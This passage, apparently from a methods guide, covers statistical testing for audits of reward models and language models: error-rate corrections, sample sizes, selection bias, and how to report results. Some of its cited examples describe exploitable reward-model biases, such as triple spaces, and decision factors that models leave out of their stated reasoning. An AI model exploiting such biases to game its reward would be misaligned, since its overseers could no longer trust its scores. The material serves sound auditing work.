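| 2 | 65 | 60 |
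| 3 | 42 | 40 |
| 4 | 12 | 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 24 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 20 |

The third e-value is the last to meet its requirement, so the auditor declares three cells, including the first.

The proof works under any dependence between the e-values. If the procedure flags $R$ cells, each has an e-value $e_i$ of at least $m/(\alpha R)$, so its contribution of $1/R$ to the false discovery proportion is at most $\alpha e_i/m$. For a cell without a real effect, this bound has expected value at most $\alpha/m$. Summing over these cells gives an FDR of at most $\alpha$. The auditor may share prompts between cells and stop collecting data for each cell at a different time.

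E-BH still needs a fixed number of cells. Ziyu Xu and Ramdas removed this requirement with e-LOND, which counts test $t$ as a finding if its e-value is at least $1/(\alpha\gamma_t(R+1))$, where $R$ is now the number of earlier findings. With the halving weights above and two earlier findings, the third test would need an e-value of about 53. The guarantee holds under any dependence between the e-values, so successive checkpoints can be tested on the same prompts. But each e-value must be valid by itself, and it isn't valid if the auditor chose the perturbation after seeing how the model scored those same prompts.

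### Scenarios proposed by a language model

A language model can propose hundreds of new scenarios in minutes. *BiasScope* (2026), a framework for finding biases in language models that judge answers, repeatedly searches for new biases and adds those it validates to a library. A list that keeps growing has no final length from which to calculate a Bonferroni threshold.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, kept the list finite and corrected for it. They looked for factors that change a language model's decision but do not appear as a justification in its written reasoning. Their tests covered seven models and three tasks: choosing job candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students. The procedure runs as follows:

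1. Group the inputs for a task into ten clusters and show three from each to a language model. It proposes concepts that might matter, such as an applicant's gender.
2. Write two versions of each test input, one that promotes the concept and one that removes it. Discard concepts whose versions differ in other relevant ways.
3. Discard concepts that the tested model already cites as a justification in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.
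4. Compare the decisions on the two versions. McNemar's test counts the inputs on which the decision changes, and checks whether one direction is more common than chance would explain.
5. Double the number of inputs at each stage, and stop early if the evidence is already strong or has little chance of becoming significant.

Early stopping uses the O'Brien-Fleming rule from clinical trials, which is very strict at first. For a model with 82 concepts, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0006, but a concept needs a p-value of about 0.000001 to pass halfway through the inputs. Unlike an e-value, this rule requires the auditor to fix the maximum number of inputs in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that stopping early saved about a third of the cost.

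Their 52 findings of bias had an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. Some were new, such as a preference for Spanish speakers in hiring and for formal language in loan applications. Most concerned gender or ethnicity. Across six of the models, all 22 gender findings favoured women and all 21 findings on race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The findings therefore represent fewer than 52 separate biases, since the procedure can count pronouns, first names and explicit mentions of gender as different concepts.

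Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because the strict thresholds suppress borderline findings. But the winner's curse tends to inflate the effect sizes that pass those thresholds, especially in tests that stopped early.

### Which concepts the denominator counts

The paper's pseudocode divides 0.05 by the number of concepts generated. The text instead divides by the number that remain after step 3, which is much smaller:

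| Task | Generated | Left after removing duplicates and poor versions | Tested, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 260 | 90 | 67 to 82 |
| Loans | 256 | 152 | 66 to 99 |
| Admissions | 131 | 79 | 10 to 17 |

The smaller count is defensible. The early filters use the wording of the inputs and the reasoning in ordinary responses, not whether a concept changed any decisions, so they do not favour concepts with lucky results. Later filters use responses to the altered inputs, and concepts dropped at that point rightly stay in the count. However, the paper also gives a typical range of 30 to 190 concepts per model, which does not fit the admissions task.

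A similar argument applies to the 30 inputs in step 1. Arcuschin and colleagues describe them as separate from the statistical testing, but one loan test used all 2,500 available inputs, so it must have included those 30. The overlap does little harm because the language model that proposed the concepts never saw the tested model's decisions.

The audit counts tests separately for each model and task, so it contains 21 test families, each with its own 5% FWER. If no concept had a real effect and the families were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 66%. The expected number of families with a false alarm is at most about one, which is small compared with 52 findings. Combining all the tests into a single family would give 1,194 tests and a p-value threshold of 0.00004. The paper gives p-values for six of its main findings as examples, and five would meet that threshold.

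One of the paper's extra comparisons does not follow the paper's own rule. It tested 281 concepts on another model and reported one as significant, a lower loan-to-income ratio, with a p-value of 0.001. The threshold for 281 tests is 0.00018, so none of the concepts was significant.

### Filters without an error rate

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used a fixed cutoff instead of a significance test. Their system predicts which of two research ideas will work better and is right 77% of the time. To find superficial features that might influence its predictions, they showed a language model five pairs of ideas, sorted by the system's preference, and asked how the two groups differed. They repeated this 500 times and kept 289 hypotheses, such as a preference for more specialised ideas.

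For each hypothesis, they measured accuracy on the pairs in which the winning idea did not have the feature more strongly. They flagged the 34 hypotheses with accuracy below 62% and cleared the other 255.

Each of these subsets contains at least a quarter of the 1,585 test pairs, so an accuracy of 62% is seven or more standard errors below 77%. Chance alone would hardly ever produce such a drop, even among 289 hypotheses. The cutoff is less reliable for clearing hypotheses. Among those it cleared, accuracy averaged 81.1% when the winner had the feature and 69.4% when it did not, and a gap of that size would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 289 tests. A feature may therefore have influenced accuracy even when its hypothesis was cleared, because clearing only means that accuracy stayed above a chosen level. Chance also affects which hypotheses fall just below the cutoff, since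 the flagged ones averaged 61.3%, with standard errors of about 1.4 to 2.5 points.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) filters explanations of a reward model's scores by editing responses. The system takes 50 pairs of responses and proposes behaviours that may have earned the higher score, such as unnecessary length. It keeps a behaviour if the reward model disagreed with human preference on the pair, adding the behaviour to the lower-scored response raised its score, and removing it from the higher-scored response lowered its score. GPT-5.5 then merges and filters the remaining behaviours, which left six for the reward model RM-Mistral-7B.

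This filter has no p-value and no correction. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, a meaningless behaviour would pass both edits a quarter of the time. In a separate evaluation on this reward model, 43 to 45% of proposed behaviours passed. If real behaviours always pass and meaningless ones pass a quarter of the time, about two in five of those that passed were meaningless. Repeating the two edits on many other pairs would separate the real behaviours from the meaningless ones.

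He and colleagues do provide some independent evidence for the final list as a whole. They retrained the reward model on examples that targeted the six behaviours, and its accuracy on a benchmark of exploitable weaknesses rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2%. This is evidence that the list as a whole is a source of useful training examples, but it doesn't support each of the six entries individually.

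### Why discovery prompts cannot confirm a weakness

Suppose an auditor tries 100 harmless perturbations on 129 prompts and picks the one with the largest fall. If the tests are independent, the chosen perturbation's t-statistic will average about 2.5, which corresponds to an effect size of 0.22 and a p-value of 0.006. Testing it again on the same prompts would give the same result, but on fresh prompts its average fall would be zero.

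A Bonferroni correction for 100 tests would remove this false alarm if the auditor had recorded all 100 attempts. But when a language model reads responses and their scores and then suggests a weakness, there is no record of how many features it considered, so the auditor doesn't know how many tests to correct for.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) solved this in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* by using three separate sets of prompts. They studied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the 26 models in the Reward Auditor grid. On the training prompts, a language model proposed features that the reward model seemed to favour, then revised the most promising ones after seeing how they scored. A typo in one sampled response led the search from spelling errors to repeated words, then extra spaces, and finally triple spaces between words.

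Each feature was then tested on a second set of prompts to see whether the reward model preferred it and another language model, acting as judge, disliked it. Both results had to be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all the features that reached this stage. After a manual check, 17 features remained. On a third, unseen set of prompts, both results were significant for 10 of the 17.

Some of the seven that failed the last test may still be real, because that test was stricter. It used a threshold of 0.01 and a partial conjunction test across three language models that rewrote the responses, whereas the second stage pooled the three. But all 17 were already significant after a Bonferroni correction on prompts the search had not used, so the drop to ten is a reason to confirm even corrected findings.

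Once a developer uses the results from a confirmation set to choose the next perturbation or repair the model, the prompts in that set become discovery prompts. A weekly audit therefore needs a supply of new confirmation prompts.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Developers can create the same bias in their own favour by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Some companies could test versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

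Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to measure the role of luck. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

Real versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is genuine. Two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, and some of that difference may be real. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the simulated gain from private testing, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. It discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The experiment with identical copies does not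 depend on their view of the competition, because any gap between the copies must come from chance.

Robustness certificates have the same problem. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a reward model, and translation lowers the confidence of each by exactly the largest tolerable margin. A non-inferiority test at the 0.05 level wrongly certifies each version 5% of the time. If the developer tests each version on its own set of prompts, the chance that at least one is certified is 64%.

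Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once. An auditor who cannot enforce such rules can ask how many versions the developer tested, then audit the chosen version on prompts the developer has never seen.

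## Choosing the number of prompts and reporting the results

The number of fresh prompts an auditor needs to retest findings depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, the correction for multiple comparisons, and how often the auditor can accept missing a real weakness. With too few prompts, the audit misses real weaknesses and overestimates the size of those it finds.

### Deriving the sample size

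Suppose a perturbation has a true effect size $e$ and the auditor tests it on $n$ independent prompts. The t-statistic is then roughly normal, with mean $e\sqrt n$ and standard deviation 1. The auditor declares the cell vulnerable if the statistic reaches $z_\alpha$, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. To give the test a power of $1-\beta$, the mean has to lie above this threshold by $z_\beta$:

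$$e\sqrt n = z_\alpha + z_\beta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha+z_\beta}{e}\right)^2.$$

For a one-sided test at the 0.05 level with 80% power, the two z-values are 1.645 and 0.842, which sum to 2.487. Detecting an effect of 0.2 therefore requires (2.487/0.2)², or about 155 prompts. A Bonferroni correction increases the number of prompts needed.

| Tests in the family | Prompts per cell for 80% power | Power with 129 prompts |
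|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 73% |
| 10 | 292 | 38% |
| 260 | 482 | 10% |
| 1,300 | 575 | 5% |

All figures are for an effect size of 0.2. Using the t-distribution instead of the normal adds one to eight prompts. The last column shows what the chat audit by Zang and colleagues could detect. With a Bonferroni correction over the whole grid, that audit would miss nine in ten effects of this size. An audit with the 529 mathematics prompts would detect about 85% of such effects.

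An effect size of 0.2 means a fall of 0.05 in preference confidence if the falls have a standard deviation of 0.25. The auditor can estimate the standard deviation from a small pilot, but should choose what size of fall to detect based on its consequences. Halving the effect size to be detected quadruples the number of prompts needed.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a similar formula for comparing two language models, using a two-sided test and adding a term for the random variation in each model's answers. That term is zero for a reward model that always gives the same text the same score, but it matters for the three general chat models in the audit, which write an explanation before their verdict. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.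 Unlimited sampling would reduce it only to about 6.6, because the questions themselves differ.

### Why a wider audit needs few extra prompts

Going from one test to 1,300 makes the threshold 1,300 times stricter but multiplies the number of prompts needed by less than four. This is because the tail of the normal curve shrinks roughly as $\exp(-z^2/2)$, so a small increase in $z$ makes a false alarm far less likely. At an effect size of 0.2, each tenfold increase in the number of tests adds about 135 prompts per cell.

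The amount of scoring grows faster, because every new cell has to be scored on all its prompts. But cells in the same prompt family can share prompts, so the auditor does not have to write new ones for each perturbation.

Card and colleagues found in 2020 that standard-sized language-processing test sets are too small to reliably detect many of the effects that papers report as significant. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a power calculator for this reason. Its simulation mode accounts for questions that are hard for both models.

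### When prompts come in groups

The formula gives $n$ for independent prompts. If prompts come in groups of $k$ and the falls within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the auditor multiplies $n$ by the design effect, $1+(k-1)\rho$. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so ten tests require 555 prompts instead of 292.

The correction can be larger on real benchmarks. Miller found that on MGSM, which asks 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each, the correct standard error, which accounts for groups of related questions, was 1.88 times the naive one. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, it was 3.05 times as large. The required sample size grows with the square of this ratio, so DROP needs about nine times as many questions as the simple formula gives.

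Repeating the same tasks is much less informative than adding new ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of language models that edit R code, used 36 tasks with 13 repeats each. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes, so 468 paired runs gave only as much information as 38 to 195 independent ones. Power depended mainly on the number of tasks, but the study's power calculation had set only the number of repeats.

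A single correlation is only an approximation if some groups are more alike than others. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests checking it against Miller's clustered standard error, which adds up the correlations directly from the data.

### Power under Benjamini-Hochberg

The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold depends on how many cells pass, so the auditor has to guess what share of cells have real weaknesses before choosing $n$. The relevant quantity is average power, the expected share of real weaknesses that the audit finds. *Average Power and λ-power in Multiple Testing Scenarios* (2018) calls the share found in a single run the true positive fraction.

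In a large family, let $\pi$ be the share of cells with a real effect and $P$ the average power. The final threshold $t$ equals $\alpha$ times the share of cells declared, which consists of $(1-\pi)t$ false alarms and $\pi P$ true findings. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{\alpha\pi P}{1-\alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

The auditor puts this threshold into the sample-size formula in place of $\alpha$. For an FDR limit of 5%, an average power of 80% and real effects of 0.2:

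| Share of cells with a real effect | Final threshold | Prompts per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.036 | 174 |
| 50% | 0.021 | 208 |
| 10% | 0.0042 | 302 |
| 1% | 0.00042 | 437 |

About half of the chat cells seem to have a real effect, which would make 208 prompts enough. In code, where only 16 of 260 cells had a significant fall, an auditor should plan for 300 or more. Using too few prompts also reduces power more when effects are rare, because fewer findings lower the significance threshold further. With 129 prompts, average power is about 52% if half of the cells have an effect of 0.2, and about 21% if a tenth do.

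### Screening on some prompts and confirming on others

Most of the scoring in a large audit goes to cells that turn out to be harmless. A loose screen can remove these cheaply. Suppose 20 of 260 cells have a real effect of 0.2, and the auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Test every cell on 160 prompts at a level of 0.10. About 18 real weaknesses and 24 harmless cells pass.
2. Retest these 42 cells on 460 fresh prompts, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/42, or 0.0012.

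A real weakness has about an 89% chance of passing each stage, and so an 80% chance of passing both. A single audit with a Bonferroni correction over all 260 cells needs 482 prompts to reach the same power.

| | One large audit | Screen and confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed response pairs to score | 125,320 | 60,920 |
| Original pairs to score, at most | 12,532 | 16,120 |
| Total | 137,852 | 77,040 |
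| Different prompts needed | 482 | 620 |

The two-stage design saves 44% of the scoring but needs 29% more prompts. It suits an auditor who can generate prompts easily and pays for a large reward model by the hour. If human experts must check which response is better for each prompt, the single audit may be cheaper. The saving depends on how rare weaknesses are. If 130 of the 260 cells had a real effect, about 129 would pass the screen, the second stage would need 532 prompts, and total scoring would fall by only 7%.

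Correcting only for the scenarios that pass screening requires the screening and testing stages to be independent. *Two-Stage Penalized Regression Screening to Detect Biomarker-Treatment Interactions in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2020) states this requirement for drug trials that screen biomarkers before testing them. Fresh prompts do not meet it if they are rewordings of the screening prompts or new versions of the same programming problem.

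The drawback of fresh prompts is that the second test doesn't use the results from the first 160. Guo and Romano (2017), in *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing*, developed a selection rule that works with Bonferroni's method and uses the same data for both stages while still controlling errors.

Some screens test a different but related hypothesis. *Two-stage Hypothesis Tests for Variable Interactions with FDR Control* (2022) first drops variables that have little effect on their own, then tests for interactions between pairs of the remaining ones. In its simulations, this took between a quarter and half as many tests as applying Benjamini-Hochberg to all pairs, with comparable power. An auditor could likewise test only combinations that include at least one perturbation that is harmful alone, but would then miss perturbations that are harmful only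 together.

### Why flagged effects look too large

The winner's curse inflates the effects of flagged cells, and the auditor can calculate by how much. If $c = z_\alpha - e\sqrt n$ and $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve, the average estimate among flagged cells is

$$e + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\varphi(c)}{\text{power}}.$$

For a true effect of 0.2 and 129 prompts, the average estimate among cells that pass is 0.24 without correction, 0.29 with Bonferroni over ten tests and 0.35 with Bonferroni over 260. A stricter correction makes the exaggeration worse because only larger estimates pass. With 482 prompts, the average with Bonferroni over 260 tests is only 0.22.

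A single follow-up test planned from the 0.35 would have about 50 prompts and a real power of only 41%.

The results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fit this pattern. The average effect size of the six cells that Benjamini-Hochberg flagged fell from 0.29 in the original chat audit to 0.12 on RewardBench prompts, while the average for the other four rose from 0.04 to 0.17. Selection would produce both the fall and the rise, but differences between the benchmarks also contributed, because changes to responses did more damage on RewardBench.

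In a two-stage audit, the fresh prompts give unbiased estimates for all the retested cells. The auditor should report all 42 estimates, because the cells that pass the second test are again a selected group.

### Intervals that allow for selection

Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem. Suppose a cell with 129 prompts and a true effect of 0.2 passes the Bonferroni threshold for 260 tests. Its ordinary 95% interval will then miss the true effect 25% of the time. *Selective Confidence Intervals for Martingale Regression Model* (2020) quotes Benjamini and Yekutieli's 2005 complaint that researchers routinely report unadjusted intervals for significant results only.

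They proposed controlling the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value. As with the FDR, the share counts as zero if the auditor reports no intervals. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes the rule. If $R$ of $m$ results are selected, each gets an interval at level $1 - Rq/m$, where $q$ is the permitted rate. In a simulation with 932 results selected from 100,000, about 4.6% of the adjusted intervals missed the true value, against a limit of 5%.

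In the chat grid, 52 of the 260 cells pass the Bonferroni threshold, so the confidence level for their intervals rises from 95% to 99%. For the flagged cell with a true effect of 0.2, this reduces the risk that the interval misses the true effect from 25% to about 5%. For the Llama model, Benjamini-Hochberg selects six of the ten cells, so the level is 1 − 6 × 0.05/10, or 97%.

| Perturbation | Effect size | Ordinary 95% interval | Adjusted 97% interval |
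|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.436 | 0.26 to 0.62 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Synonyms | 0.435 | 0.25 to 0.62 | 0.24 to 0.63 |
| Headings and lists | 0.255 | 0.08 to 0.43 | 0.06 to 0.45 |
| Typing errors | 0.228 | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.03 to 0.42 |
| Random web link | 0.205 | 0.03 to 0.38 | 0.01 to 0.40 |
| Random username | 0.170 | 0.00 to 0.34 | −0.02 to 0.36 |

The adjusted interval for usernames includes zero even though the cell is significant, because the audit tests only for falls, while the interval allows for error in both directions. The matching one-sided 97% lower limit is just above zero. It agrees with the test result because the adjusted intervals and Benjamini-Hochberg use the same thresholds.

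The adjustment widens each interval but leaves it centred on an estimate that is probably too high. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) points out that the intervals for the most extreme results still miss the true value too often, while those for moderate results miss it less often than necessary. The adjusted intervals also depend on which results count as selected. If the auditor reports every cell, the adjustment leaves the ordinary intervals unchanged, as *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) notes, but a reader may still look only at the largest estimates. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) calls the rule quite conservative because it ignores how the results were selected. The rule's basic proof also assumes independent estimates, and estimates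 from cells that share prompts are not independent.

### An unflagged cell is not a safe cell

Benjamini-Hochberg does not flag the Llama model's cell for translation with restructuring, which has an effect size of 0.149 and a p-value of 0.047. The standard error is about 0.089, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.149 + 1.645 × 0.089, or 0.29. The data are compatible with a larger effect than the one estimated for headings and lists, which the audit did flag. On RewardBench prompts, the same perturbation had an effect size of 0.44, the largest of the ten for this model.

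Selection matters here too, because a cell can go undetected by chance. Four of the ten cells are unflagged, so the false-coverage rule gives a confidence level of 98%, which raises the upper limit to 0.33.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* compares its results with the smallest effect it could detect with 80% power. For one model this minimum was 34.9 percentage points, so the paper concludes that an effect of 27.6 points can neither be shown nor ruled out. A confidence limit is a better guide, because an observed effect only about 70% as large as that minimum can be statistically significant.

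An auditor who wants to call a cell safe needs a non-inferiority test. The same sample-size formula applies, with $e$ as the distance between the true effect and the margin. With a margin of 0.2 in effect size, one test needs 155 prompts if the perturbation has no effect, but 618 if its true effect is 0.1.

### What others need to recheck the results

Zang and colleagues publish an effect size for every cell, including the unremarkable ones, which many audits don't do. Their main omission is the p-values, which readers have to reconstruct. For the training experiment, the main text gives GPT-4o as the judge, but the appendix gives GPT-5.

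Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and groups, standard errors, and paired differences between models. For an audit with many tests, the report should contain:

- every cell tested, including those the auditor dropped, with the reason for dropping them
- the claim, the test family, the error rate and its limit, and the correction method
- the null hypothesis, the direction of the test, any margin, and the number of sign flips
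- the raw p-value of each cell as a number, so that readers can apply a different correction
- the mean fall, its standard deviation, and the effect size with an interval, stating whether the interval allows for selection
- the number of prompts and of independent groups of prompts in each cell
- the versions of the reward model and scoring software, and how many other versions the developer tried
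- every decision made after seeing results, such as a new perturbation, an excluded prompt or a change of test family

Software can help with the first two items. *evalci* applies Holm's method or Benjamini-Hochberg to all pairs of models, so a user cannot correct only for the comparisons that look interesting. The most useful addition is a file with the fall for each prompt in each cell. For the chat grid, that would be 33,540 numbers, enough to rerun every test and estimate the correlations between cells.

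A report on the Llama model could read as follows. The results come from the published tables, but the account of the planning is invented.

> The auditors tested whether ten perturbations lower the preference confidence of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, using 129 independent chat prompts from RM-Bench with one response pair each. Before scoring, they defined the ten tests as one family and chose one-sided paired t-tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg method at an FDR of 5%. Confidence fell significantly under six perturbations: translation (effect size 0.44, interval 0.24 to 0.64, p = 0.000001), synonyms (0.44, 0.24 to 0.63, p = 0.000001), headings and lists (0.26, 0.06 to 0.45, p = 0.0022), typing errors (0.23, 0.03 to 0.42, p = 0.0054), a random web link (0.21, 0.01 to 0.40, p = 0.011) and a random username (0.17, −0.02 to 0.36, p = 0.028). These are two-sided 97% intervals, adjusted for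 the selection of six perturbations out of ten. The results for extra spaces (0.15, p = 0.049), translation with restructuring (0.15, p = 0.047), lengthening (−0.04, p = 0.69) and emphasis marks (−0.10, p = 0.87) were not significant. Their adjusted upper limits range from 0.08 to 0.33, so the audit does not show that the model withstands these four perturbations. After seeing these results, the auditors repeated the tests on chat prompts from RewardBench. Confidence fell again under translation, synonyms, and headings and lists, barely changed under typing errors, and rose slightly under the web link and the username. The accompanying file lists the fall for every prompt and perturbation.
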